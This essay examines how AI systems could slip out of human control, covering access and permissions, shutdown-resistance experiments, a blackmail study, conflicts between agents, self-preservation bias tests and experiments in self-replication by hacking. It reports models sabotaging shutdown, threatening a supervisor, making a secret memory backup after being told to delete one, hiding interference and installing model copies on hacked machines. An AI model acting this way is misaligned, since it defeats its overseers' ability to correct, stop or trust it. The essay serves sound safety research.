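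If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions need people less. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind its rivals. As people earn less, they pay less tax, and a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to its citizens. People who lose influence over the economy therefore find it harder to keep influence over the state, which could otherwise have protected their place in the economy.

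Gradual loss of control does not require an AI system to resist anyone. Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen without "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities" and could end in an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise lists the competence of the AI as "variable" for this risk. It gives the risk's defining features as the involvement of many systems and their deep integration into society.

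Narrow systems might be enough to cause loss of control. Recommendation algorithms are the obvious candidates, since they already influence what billions of people see. A video site's algorithm might predict which video each viewer will watch for longest and show that one first. It can change what a country talks about without any representation of countries or politics.

A video company could replace its recommendation algorithm tonight with a list of the newest videos. It would probably lose viewers to its competitors, which is a strong reason not to, but a law that applied to the competitors too would remove much of that reason. A country with superb recommendation algorithms and no other AI would still need its workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The algorithms could weaken people's influence over their government by distorting public debate, but institutions would still depend on human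 labour, which is central to the argument.

A large collection of specialist systems, much like the services Drexler describes, would come closer to making people unnecessary. One might replace translators, another drivers and another accountants. But as long as the collection stayed the same, people could move to work that nobody had automated, and institutions would need them for it. To make people unnecessary, someone would have to keep producing new systems faster than people found new work. By then the collection as a whole would have something close to general intelligence, even if no single system did.

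*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even without a sudden leap, then, such scenarios may still need AI to become very capable eventually. Narrow systems are probably not enough to cause the permanent disempowerment of humanity that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

They could be enough for a less extreme loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes a gradual form, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Simple software could cause much of this weakening, as in the example of the banks that dismissed their loan officers, and the critical event might then be a solar storm or a bad update.

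### How much can these cases prove?

The worms and trading programs had no general intelligence, and most had nothing anyone would call intelligence. They are therefore conclusive evidence that people can temporarily lose control of software that lacks general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that people could lose control of such software permanently, because someone usually found a countermeasure eventually, and none of these programs could adapt to it. This fits the argument that a system would need broad abilities to survive a long contest with people who keep changing their methods.

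These cases are reassuring only up to a point. The historical record could never include a program that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it. It could include smaller permanent losses, such as a worm that people never managed to remove from a network they badly needed. None of these cases ended in such a loss, which is real grounds for reassurance, though it is only weak evidence about the most extreme outcomes.

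The Morris worm did limited harm, but a similarly simple program could do more. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without being detected. Morris chose not to add these functions, which would not have required a more intelligent program.

People also recovered by using equipment that the software had not affected. In 1988 they shared information about the worm by telephone and fax, and Maersk used its unaffected computer in Ghana. As organisations move more of their work onto connected computers, they may lose these alternatives, and the same simple program could become harder to stop. A university in 1988 could disconnect from the internet for a week and suffer little more than delayed e-mail and research, but a hospital that needs its network to read prescriptions and run its laboratories could not, even if the worm were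 no more sophisticated than Morris's.

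## Does the range of possible actions matter more than the range of intelligence?

Knight Capital's faulty program had almost no intelligence, but it could send orders to the stock market. Cases like this suggest that a system's danger depends more on what it can affect than on how broadly it can think. If so, anyone assessing whether a limited AI could get out of control should look at what it is connected to before looking at its abilities.

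Most people would agree that an AI system's range of possible actions and its range of intelligence both matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the potential for consequential action as a combination of capability, autonomy and access, and points out that identical models can carry different risks if one is in an isolated test environment and the other can use tools. It is harder to show that access matters more than capability.

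### What an action space consists of

A system's action space is the set of things it can do, given its tools, permissions and connections. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) focuses on tools, which are functions a model can call to read, analyse or change something in the outside world. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it either a tool made for that purpose, a web browser with the login details, or the ability to run code with an access key. Removing one of these would not block access if ChatGPT still had another. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) therefore recommends judging agents by the actions they can carry out, such as running code, rather than by their particular tools.

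Some tools expand the range of actions a model can take much more than others. A tool that sends cryptocurrency adds one action, whereas control of a mouse lets a model do much of what a person can do at a computer.

Permissions determine what a system may do with its tools. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) models an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its tools, E the environment it runs in, and P its authority and privileges. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires. For example, an agent that runs under an administrator's account but only has to summarise reports has far more authority than it needs.

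A system's connections include the people and programs that act on its output, even if the system has no tools. Speed matters too, because a fast system can leave people too little time to respond. Someone who could easily reverse one bad trade may be unable to reverse a thousand every second. Chin and colleagues count reaction time and reach among the things people need to stay in control.

Stein treats autonomy separately because it depends on how people configure a system. Two assistants can have the same tools even if one asks for approval before every step and the other takes a hundred steps from a single instruction.

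The range of actions available to AI agents is growing quickly. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that period, tools that directly change something rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a computer or browser. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures do not measure how often agents called the tools.

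### Four systems compared

A superhuman chess engine that can only output moves is harmless, but this is poor evidence that access matters most, because the engine's action space and intelligence are both narrow. A better test is to widen one and leave the other unchanged. Suppose someone connects the engine to a command line with administrator privileges. The engine outputs "Nf3", the computer returns an error, and nothing else happens. Taken literally, that claim implies that the engine has become much more dangerous, which is false.

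Knight's program, a simple one with direct access to a market, supports the claim better. It did not need broad intelligence to cause a huge loss, because programmers had already put its few possible actions into a form the market would accept. The claim holds here for damage and for a brief loss of control, but not for resistance to being stopped.

A text-only language model has far more knowledge than either of these, but if the claim is right, it will do little by itself. Stein agrees that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act. How much the model can do depends on its users, however. If an engineer runs its commands without reading them, the model effectively has the engineer's access.

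If the range of possible actions matters more than the range of intelligence, giving the same model a command line and credentials should make it much more dangerous, and it clearly does. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the kind of harm changes when an agent can execute actions as well as respond, because a failure that would have disclosed information can now corrupt the agent's environment. Stein mentions agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

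The last comparison is the most informative because only the model's access changes. It shows that access matters greatly for a system with broad or uneven abilities. It does not show that access matters more than breadth, since the same command line was useless to the chess engine. The two factors seem to multiply, so a system that completely lacks one gains nothing from more of the other. Which factor matters more depends on which one the system has less of.

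### Why start with access?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, recommend that policymakers deal with an AI system's surroundings before its capabilities. They think a framework based on capabilities and propensities (what a system can do and what it tends to do) would be "intuitive and ideal", but that nobody can yet build a good one:

- Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* includes persuasion and offensive hacking, while the European Union's Code of Practice adds behaviours such as power-seeking.
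- They also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, it is unclear whether a system that can acquire resources and adapt must also be able to copy itself to pose a threat.
- Nobody knows how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind set one at substantially accelerating AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control, and limits on single capabilities usually ignore what several could do together.

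This argument is about what policymakers can act on now. People who cite the framework as evidence that access contributes more to the risk are reading too much into it.

Stix and colleagues propose limits on three things, one of which is the deployment context, meaning a system's use and its environment. A military system that transliterates old documents is in a very different context from one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues consider a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

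Affordances are the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world, such as an internet connection. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the system's task needs each affordance, and considering every action that affordance makes possible. For instance, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could allocate more computing power to itself.

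Permissions are what people authorise a system to do with its affordances. A system might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read it. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to permissions. Under this computer security rule, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. They are especially wary of permission to run arbitrary code, because a system can then act without its overseers knowing.

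These proposals work even on systems that nobody fully understands. An operator can withhold a bank password without knowing whether a model could drain the account. But the limits also make systems less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to relax them. The rapid growth in action tools that Stein measured suggests that this pressure is real, although a system with more tools is not necessarily poorly controlled.

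### Intelligence and power

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives a more theoretical reason to concentrate on access. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the important property is power, the ability to modify one's environment, which writers on superintelligence often confuse with intelligence. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools.

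Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path to loss of control into two steps. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and greater power might then lead to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical of relying on such alignment and would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power. They think that requiring a person to approve every action tends to fail too, because the person starts to approve everything automatically or a less careful competitor wins. They favour least privilege, monitoring, circuit breakers and designs that let people reverse a system's actions.

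Kapoor and Narayanan do not think superhuman speed makes much difference. Speed explains why AI is so good at chess, but they say few real tasks require it, and that for those few, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people are good at building narrow automatic tools while keeping control of the whole system. Knight Capital's staff lost control of such a tool, which is awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The two could fairly reply that Knight lacked the circuit breakers they recommend. But their optimism then depends on companies installing such safeguards, and Knight did not, despite a strong financial incentive to do so.

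In September 2025 they restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so a system could not overcome them just by improving its own design. They also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In a footnote they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself recursively.

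Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs relies on organisations being slow to adopt new technology. In May 2026, they added the qualification that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. An AI system that had escaped would not have to wait either, though it would still need computers and money.

Patel (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Technical ability does not guarantee power either, since Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor.

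A reader commenting on Patel's post objects that a brilliant physicist may fail at politics because they don't understand people, whereas one AI could understand both physics and people and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a serious objection to the idea that intelligence brings little power, but it concerns an AI with broad abilities. For limited systems, Patel's argument is more worrying than reassuring, because if power comes mostly from authority that people grant, institutions could give a great deal of it to software that understands very little.

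### A wide action space takes skill to use

The chess engine with the command line illustrates one of the main objections to treating access as more important than intelligence. A system needs broad competence to choose useful actions from those its tools make possible. Stein calls the ability to break a large objective into steps and adapt the plan over time "goal complexity", and attributes it to a system's model and memory rather than its tools. Without that ability, a system with unrestricted internet access would probably struggle to evade people looking for it.

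The objection is much weaker for damage, because destroying something usually takes less skill than keeping it going. A single wrong command can erase a database, whereas staying online for a year on rented computers takes a long series of correct decisions. A broad but weak system with wide access is therefore likely to do harm well before it can resist anyone effectively.

People can also supply the competence in advance, as Robert Morris did for his worm.

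### A system may widen its own action space

The other main objection is that people may not be able to keep a system's access fixed. A model with a command line can write new tools, look for passwords in files, or exploit a software flaw, and one with only a chat window can ask its users for more access. Stix and colleagues concede that advanced systems may persuade people to relax the limits or find unforeseen ways around them. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes a more general version of this objection from a paper by Aguirre, who expects AI to "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

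Kapoor and Narayanan are right that these limits are external, but an external limit is usually a piece of software or a person's decision, and a system may be able to influence either. AI systems already routinely help extend the range of actions open to agents in some ways. Stein found that the share of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) made with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This shows that AI systems can now make new tools, but it is not evidence that they seek access for themselves, since people presumably asked for most of that help.

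An AI system needs skill to widen its own access, but that skill might be quite narrow, so a system that is weak overall may not stay within the limits people set. Hacking is the obvious example. Each computer a system breaks into may contain tools and credentials it did not have before, so skill at hacking can substitute for access in a way that skill at chess or translation cannot.

A hypothetical example shows how skill and access interact. Suppose a system has 20 separate routes to wider access, and a barrier on each holds 99% of the time. The chance that at least one barrier fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the operators remove all but five routes, it falls to about 5%. If the system is a better hacker and each barrier holds only 90% of the time, the chance is about 88% with 20 routes and 41% with five. Removing routes helps in both cases, but the better hacker with five routes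 is still more likely to get through than the weaker one with 20. If the operators also put a second, independent barrier behind the first on each of the five routes, the better hacker's chance falls to about 5%.

The reply therefore doesn't establish that access alone determines the risk, but the objection doesn't show that general intelligence is necessary either. How much skill a system needs depends on the barrier. A small language model may find an administrator's password left in a text file, while breaking out of a well-isolated computer may be beyond any hacker.

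To widen its own access, though, a system would need more than skill at finding flaws in code. It must also notice that something is blocking it, attack that barrier, and use what lies behind it. Like the system Carlsmith describes, which is skilled at hacking and self-copying, it would therefore have uneven abilities rather than a single specialty.

### One model at three levels of access

Suppose a small company uses a language model to help pay its suppliers. The model is competent but uneven. At the lowest level of access, it answers questions in a chat window. At the middle level, it reads invoices and drafts payments, and an employee approves each one. At the highest level, it has a command line, an internet connection, an administrator's password and the company's payment details, and nobody approves its actions.

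| Route to loss of control | Chat window only | Drafts payments for approval | Command line, internet and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doing harm faster than people can react** | Closed | Mostly closed, because each payment waits for a person | Open: it could send hundreds of payments or delete the accounts overnight |
| **Making the company dependent on it** | Open | Open | Open |
| **Persuading people to give it more access** | Open, through its answers | Open, through notes on its drafts | Open, and it could also contact outsiders |
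| **Breaking through technical limits** | Closed, unless someone runs code that it writes | Open only if it can reach a flaw in the payment software | Open: it could attack other computers from this one |
| **Hindering oversight** | Only by misleading people | Only by misleading people | Open: it could delete records or change passwords |
| **Continuing to run elsewhere** | Closed | Closed | Partly open: it could rent a server and start another agent there |

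"Open" means only that access no longer prevents something. A weak model at the highest level might try to rent a server but get stuck on the payment form. If the model itself runs on its developer's computers, the new agent would also stop working once the developer cut off its account.

Most of the ways the model could resist or outlast its operators require the highest level of access, so restricting access would greatly reduce the risk without changing the model. Dependence, however, can develop even with minimal access. Like the banks that dismissed their loan officers, the company could come to depend on the model, even if employees used it only through a chat window.

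The company also has to know which level it is really at. In some tests in 2026, models had internet access that the testers had not intended. The company therefore gets stronger evidence by using the model's own account to try to reach everything that should be out of bounds than by listing the tools it meant to provide.

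## Experiments on language models that face shutdown or rivals

Several research groups have given language models broad access of this kind, usually a command line, and then told them that they were about to be shut down. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown. Unlike the gridworld agent, a language model can read a notice that a shutdown is coming and roughly interpret it without further training.

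### A shutdown notice during a maths task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and has since revised it. It tested 13 leading models of the time, in more than 100,000 trials according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the computer down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

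In those trials, the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when the message stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

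The position of the instruction mattered too. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 trials when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, repeated that condition 100 times and found resistance in about 15% of runs. The two results are compatible because the second experiment had so few runs.

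*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the resistance came mostly from one of the 13 models, Grok 4, and that the task could not have caused any significant harm. The second point is correct, but the first slightly understates resistance by other models, since o4-mini resisted shutdown in nearly a quarter of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

The behaviour required very little ability. The model had to understand the notice, connect it to a file on its computer, and carry out a plan of one or two steps. It also had to recognise that the shutdown would stop its own work, which takes some situational awareness, but it did not need to know anything about the people running the test. Most models that can do ordinary command-line work probably have these skills. Palisade had also left the shutdown mechanism where the model could access it.

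### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not do both. The team rebuilt the experiment and read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The team used a stricter test than Palisade, counting a model as complying only if its next action was to run the shutdown command. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time, though many of its other actions were fairly innocent, such as handing in its answers early. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

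The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained exactly how to comply. Compliance rose to 100% over 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, a warning that should have triggered any drive to survive. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. The BlueDot Impact participant also found no resistance from o4-mini in 100 runs with similar wording, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

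In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This result is the most informative because a model with a strong drive to keep running would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

One of the critics' main replies was that the original instruction was hardly ambiguous, because it asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The DeepMind researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably suspect a trick. The comparison is plausible for an odd test with trivial maths problems, but people also give AI agents odd tasks in ordinary work.

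The other reply was in effect Russell's argument about fetching the coffee, which doesn't depend on a fixed desire to survive. Clearer instructions may outweigh this reasoning in only one case. Operators would then have to foresee and forbid every other unwanted action that might help with a task. The DeepMind researchers agreed that their wording might not work elsewhere, but argued that a goal a model takes from its instructions is much easier to manage than one it carries from task to task, because people can change the instructions.

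Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about motive. A model that blocks a shutdown because it has misjudged which instruction comes first is still resisting. But ambiguity is a more hopeful explanation than a survival drive, since it suggests that a sentence or two of clarification can often fix the problem. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, the model on which such clarifications had worked least well.

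### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, also from 2025, gave models access to a fictional company's e-mails. The e-mails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The study covered 16 models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak company secrets or let someone die.

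Blackmail takes much more understanding than blocking a shutdown script. The model had to combine facts from separate messages, recognise that the affair was a secret, and predict that fear of exposure might change a person's decision. Still, the plan was short, and the scenario supplied the secret, the deadline and a way to send the threat. The model did not have to spend weeks searching for a weakness or deal with a victim who fought back.

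The study measured whether models made the threat but did not test whether it would have worked. A real supervisor could have defeated it by confessing or by asking a colleague to switch the system off. Uuk and colleagues add that the design gave the model no harmless way to preserve its goal, so the models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve.

Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on text, and that later safety training failed to discourage it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to 3%. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a blackmail rate of zero on the test.

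Part of the drop to zero is probably due to the models recognising that they were being tested. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic, in a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, does not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, which is still far below 96%.

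### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic's red team in August 2026, describes an experiment that involved no threat of shutdown. The team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models, gave three copies of the same model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any indication that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and the team ran 120 for each model.

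Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and programs, and some disguised their own work to protect it. In many episodes, one agent won by locking the others out. In other episodes, all but one agent gave up, or the agents realised that they simply had conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to intervene.

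This experiment is closer than the others to the contest described in the argument that loss of control requires general intelligence, because the opponents responded to each other's moves. The agents had to notice interference, guess its source, and find a new approach when the last one failed. They were skilled at programming and had extensive permissions on the shared machine, so the result is weak evidence about less capable systems or those with narrow access. They also fought other agents rather than people, and the researchers could have ended any episode by switching off the machines.

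The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended the conflict by force or never resolved it. The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, though in some runs one agent first locked out the others and restored their access later. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents ended the fighting without any user's agreement by holding a performance contest, after which the losers abandoned their own users' instructions.

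### Do stronger models resist more?

The three most capable models that Palisade tested resisted shutdown most, which may reflect a greater tendency to resist, a greater ability to succeed, or both. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so a weaker model that tried to block the shutdown and failed would have counted as compliant, and the ability to succeed almost certainly increases with general capability.

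Tests that only ask a model to make a choice come closer to isolating the tendency. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better AI system might replace an existing one. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same performance figures, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often it favoured the system it was playing both times.

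Most of the models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Across the 23 models, the rate correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Letting a model reason at greater length reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B, a small model, favoured itself in 86% of scenarios without written reasoning and 42% with it.

By contrast, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive at All Costs* that powerful models were strongly inclined to do something harmful to avoid their own shutdown rather than accept it. They gave 20 models this choice and asked each for two answers, one to show users and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 1% of its public answers and 93% of its hidden ones.

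The two studies tested some of the same models:

| Model | Correct on GPQA | Favoured itself in both roles (Migliarini and colleagues) | Chose harm in its "inner thought" (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69% | 32% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 55% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 52% | 0.1% |

Refusals partly explain the low figures for the two gpt-oss models in the last column, since the larger one declined to choose in nearly every case. Even so, the rankings differ so much that the tests can hardly be measuring one stable trait. Asking a model to play a system facing replacement, or to invent a secret thought, may mainly show what kind of character it writes. Neither test required the model to interfere with anything.

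A small simulation had similarly mixed results. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put pairs of agents in a world with no food, where either could attack the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller version of GPT-4o never did. When told to fetch treasure by crossing deadly poison, several smaller models mostly refused, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always obeyed. The reported figures are consistent with only six trials per condition.

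The tendency to resist thus appears in both small and large models, and there is no good evidence that it rises steadily with capability. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself in only 3.5% of scenarios in the replacement test, despite a high GPQA score. Anthropic's newer models also blackmail less and make truces more often than its older ones, but the newer models can do more damage when they use force.

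### Is an assigned task motive enough?

The conflicting agents had no reason to fight except their assignments, and the models in DeepMind's version of the shutdown test stopped resisting once they had finished the maths. Both results suggest that an assigned task can be enough to make a model fight other agents or resist shutdown.

A more realistic experiment supports the same conclusion. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, such as saving the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, usually forbidden, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models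 took the shortcut in about 2% of their runs.

When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that the models could finish the task only by using the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The low overall rate is good news, but it also means that the near-certain resistance in Palisade's first test is a poor guide to how often models would resist in ordinary work.

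Some results are harder to explain by an assigned task. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown. When its operator began to wind it down, it made a public backup of its memory and wrote "I can't risk being deleted". After the operator told it to remove the backup, it made a secret one.

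This behaviour could reflect a wish to survive, or it could be imitation, since stories about AI systems fighting for their lives are common in the text models train on. Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures, so one of their transcripts doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

In another of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. It objected that the experiment would stop another model from withdrawing its consent to training, so its motive was apparently neither survival nor the task. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but with one exception they told the team.

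A system can therefore resist being stopped without valuing its own existence. It only needs a task that stopping would interrupt, enough understanding to see this, and a way to prevent the interruption. A language model can do this the first time it meets a situation, so an operator will find the behaviour hard to rule out in advance.

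## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves to new machines

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and runs there without human help. Whenever a model resisted shutdown in a laboratory, the researchers could still stop it by switching off the machine it ran on. That would not work if the model had already copied itself to other people's computers. A system can replicate without resisting shutdown, so replication matters mostly because it could make a system impossible to stop.

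In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose evaluation team later became the research organisation METR, studied whether language models could acquire resources and adapt to new problems as well as copy themselves. They warned that once a system can do all this, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do.

### Why hacking is the likeliest narrow route

People looking for a limited system that might spread out of control usually choose one that is good at breaking into computers, such as Turchin and Denkenberger's virus or Carlsmith's self-copying hacker.

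A machine can check whether a break-in worked by testing whether the attacker can run commands as the target's administrator. Developers can therefore train and test a model on thousands of practice targets without paying anyone to judge the results, and the model can detect which of its methods have failed during an attack. It is much harder to check whether a speech changed anyone's mind or whether a five-year business plan was any good.

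An AI system can hack other machines entirely through a network connection, so it needs no robots, laboratory or staff. The internet has an enormous number of targets, many of them badly maintained, and the system can still spread if its attacks on nearly all of them fail.

Most importantly, one successful break-in can supply the computing power for the next. The new copy uses the victim's processor and electricity to make its own attempts, so each success adds another attacker.

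Strong hacking ability is now available in open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, can build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

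After breaking into a machine, an AI system must still get a copy of itself running there. The Morris worm was a small program that could run on the machines it attacked. A language model is a very large file that needs a powerful processor and a lot of supporting software, and someone or something has to install the model and that software. Every system in the experiments below is a language model that can read error messages, write programs and hold a conversation, so even the smaller, weaker ones are not narrow in the way a chess engine is.

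### From separate tasks to a complete copy

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the families, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would meet it.

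The models of the time handled cloud companies' interfaces well, but struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines. UK AISI added that a model that passed every individual task might still be unable to combine them. The benchmark's conclusion, that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, applies to models that are now several generations old.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether models could complete the whole task of copying themselves. They put each of 32 models into the same harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory, information and a sequence of steps. They told each model to create a running copy of itself in a new container, a kind of simulated computer. The model had to move its own files there, work out which supporting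 programs were missing, install them, and start everything up. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran and responded to messages.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters and can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. The best systems succeeded seven times.

The experiment required no break-in, because the researchers supplied the passkey to the new container. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on an earlier paper by the same team, reasonably argues that the system fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation but did copy its weights and harness and adjust its approach after errors.

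Pan and colleagues also compared success at copying with scores on LiveBench, a general test of reasoning, mathematics, language and coding. No system with an average score below 39 succeeded, and above that level success tended to rise with the score (correlation about 0.7). Copying therefore seems to depend more on general competence than on a specialized skill. But that competence was modest, since even the best models in the study ranked well below the leading closed models of the time.

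### Adding a break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026). For the experiment, the researchers set up a target machine hosting a website with one deliberate flaw. They told each model to break in, find the login details stored there, and install a working model and harness on the machine.

In the most quoted result, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another machine and installed a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The researchers gave Claude Qwen's weights to install because Claude's own weights stay on its developer's computers, so Claude was not copying itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the same in 33% of its runs. If one of these copies went on to attack another machine, it would do so with Qwen's skill, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

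Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of its runs. GPT-5.4 had the same rate, but Qwen's task was easier because it had much smaller files to move.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
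| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) |
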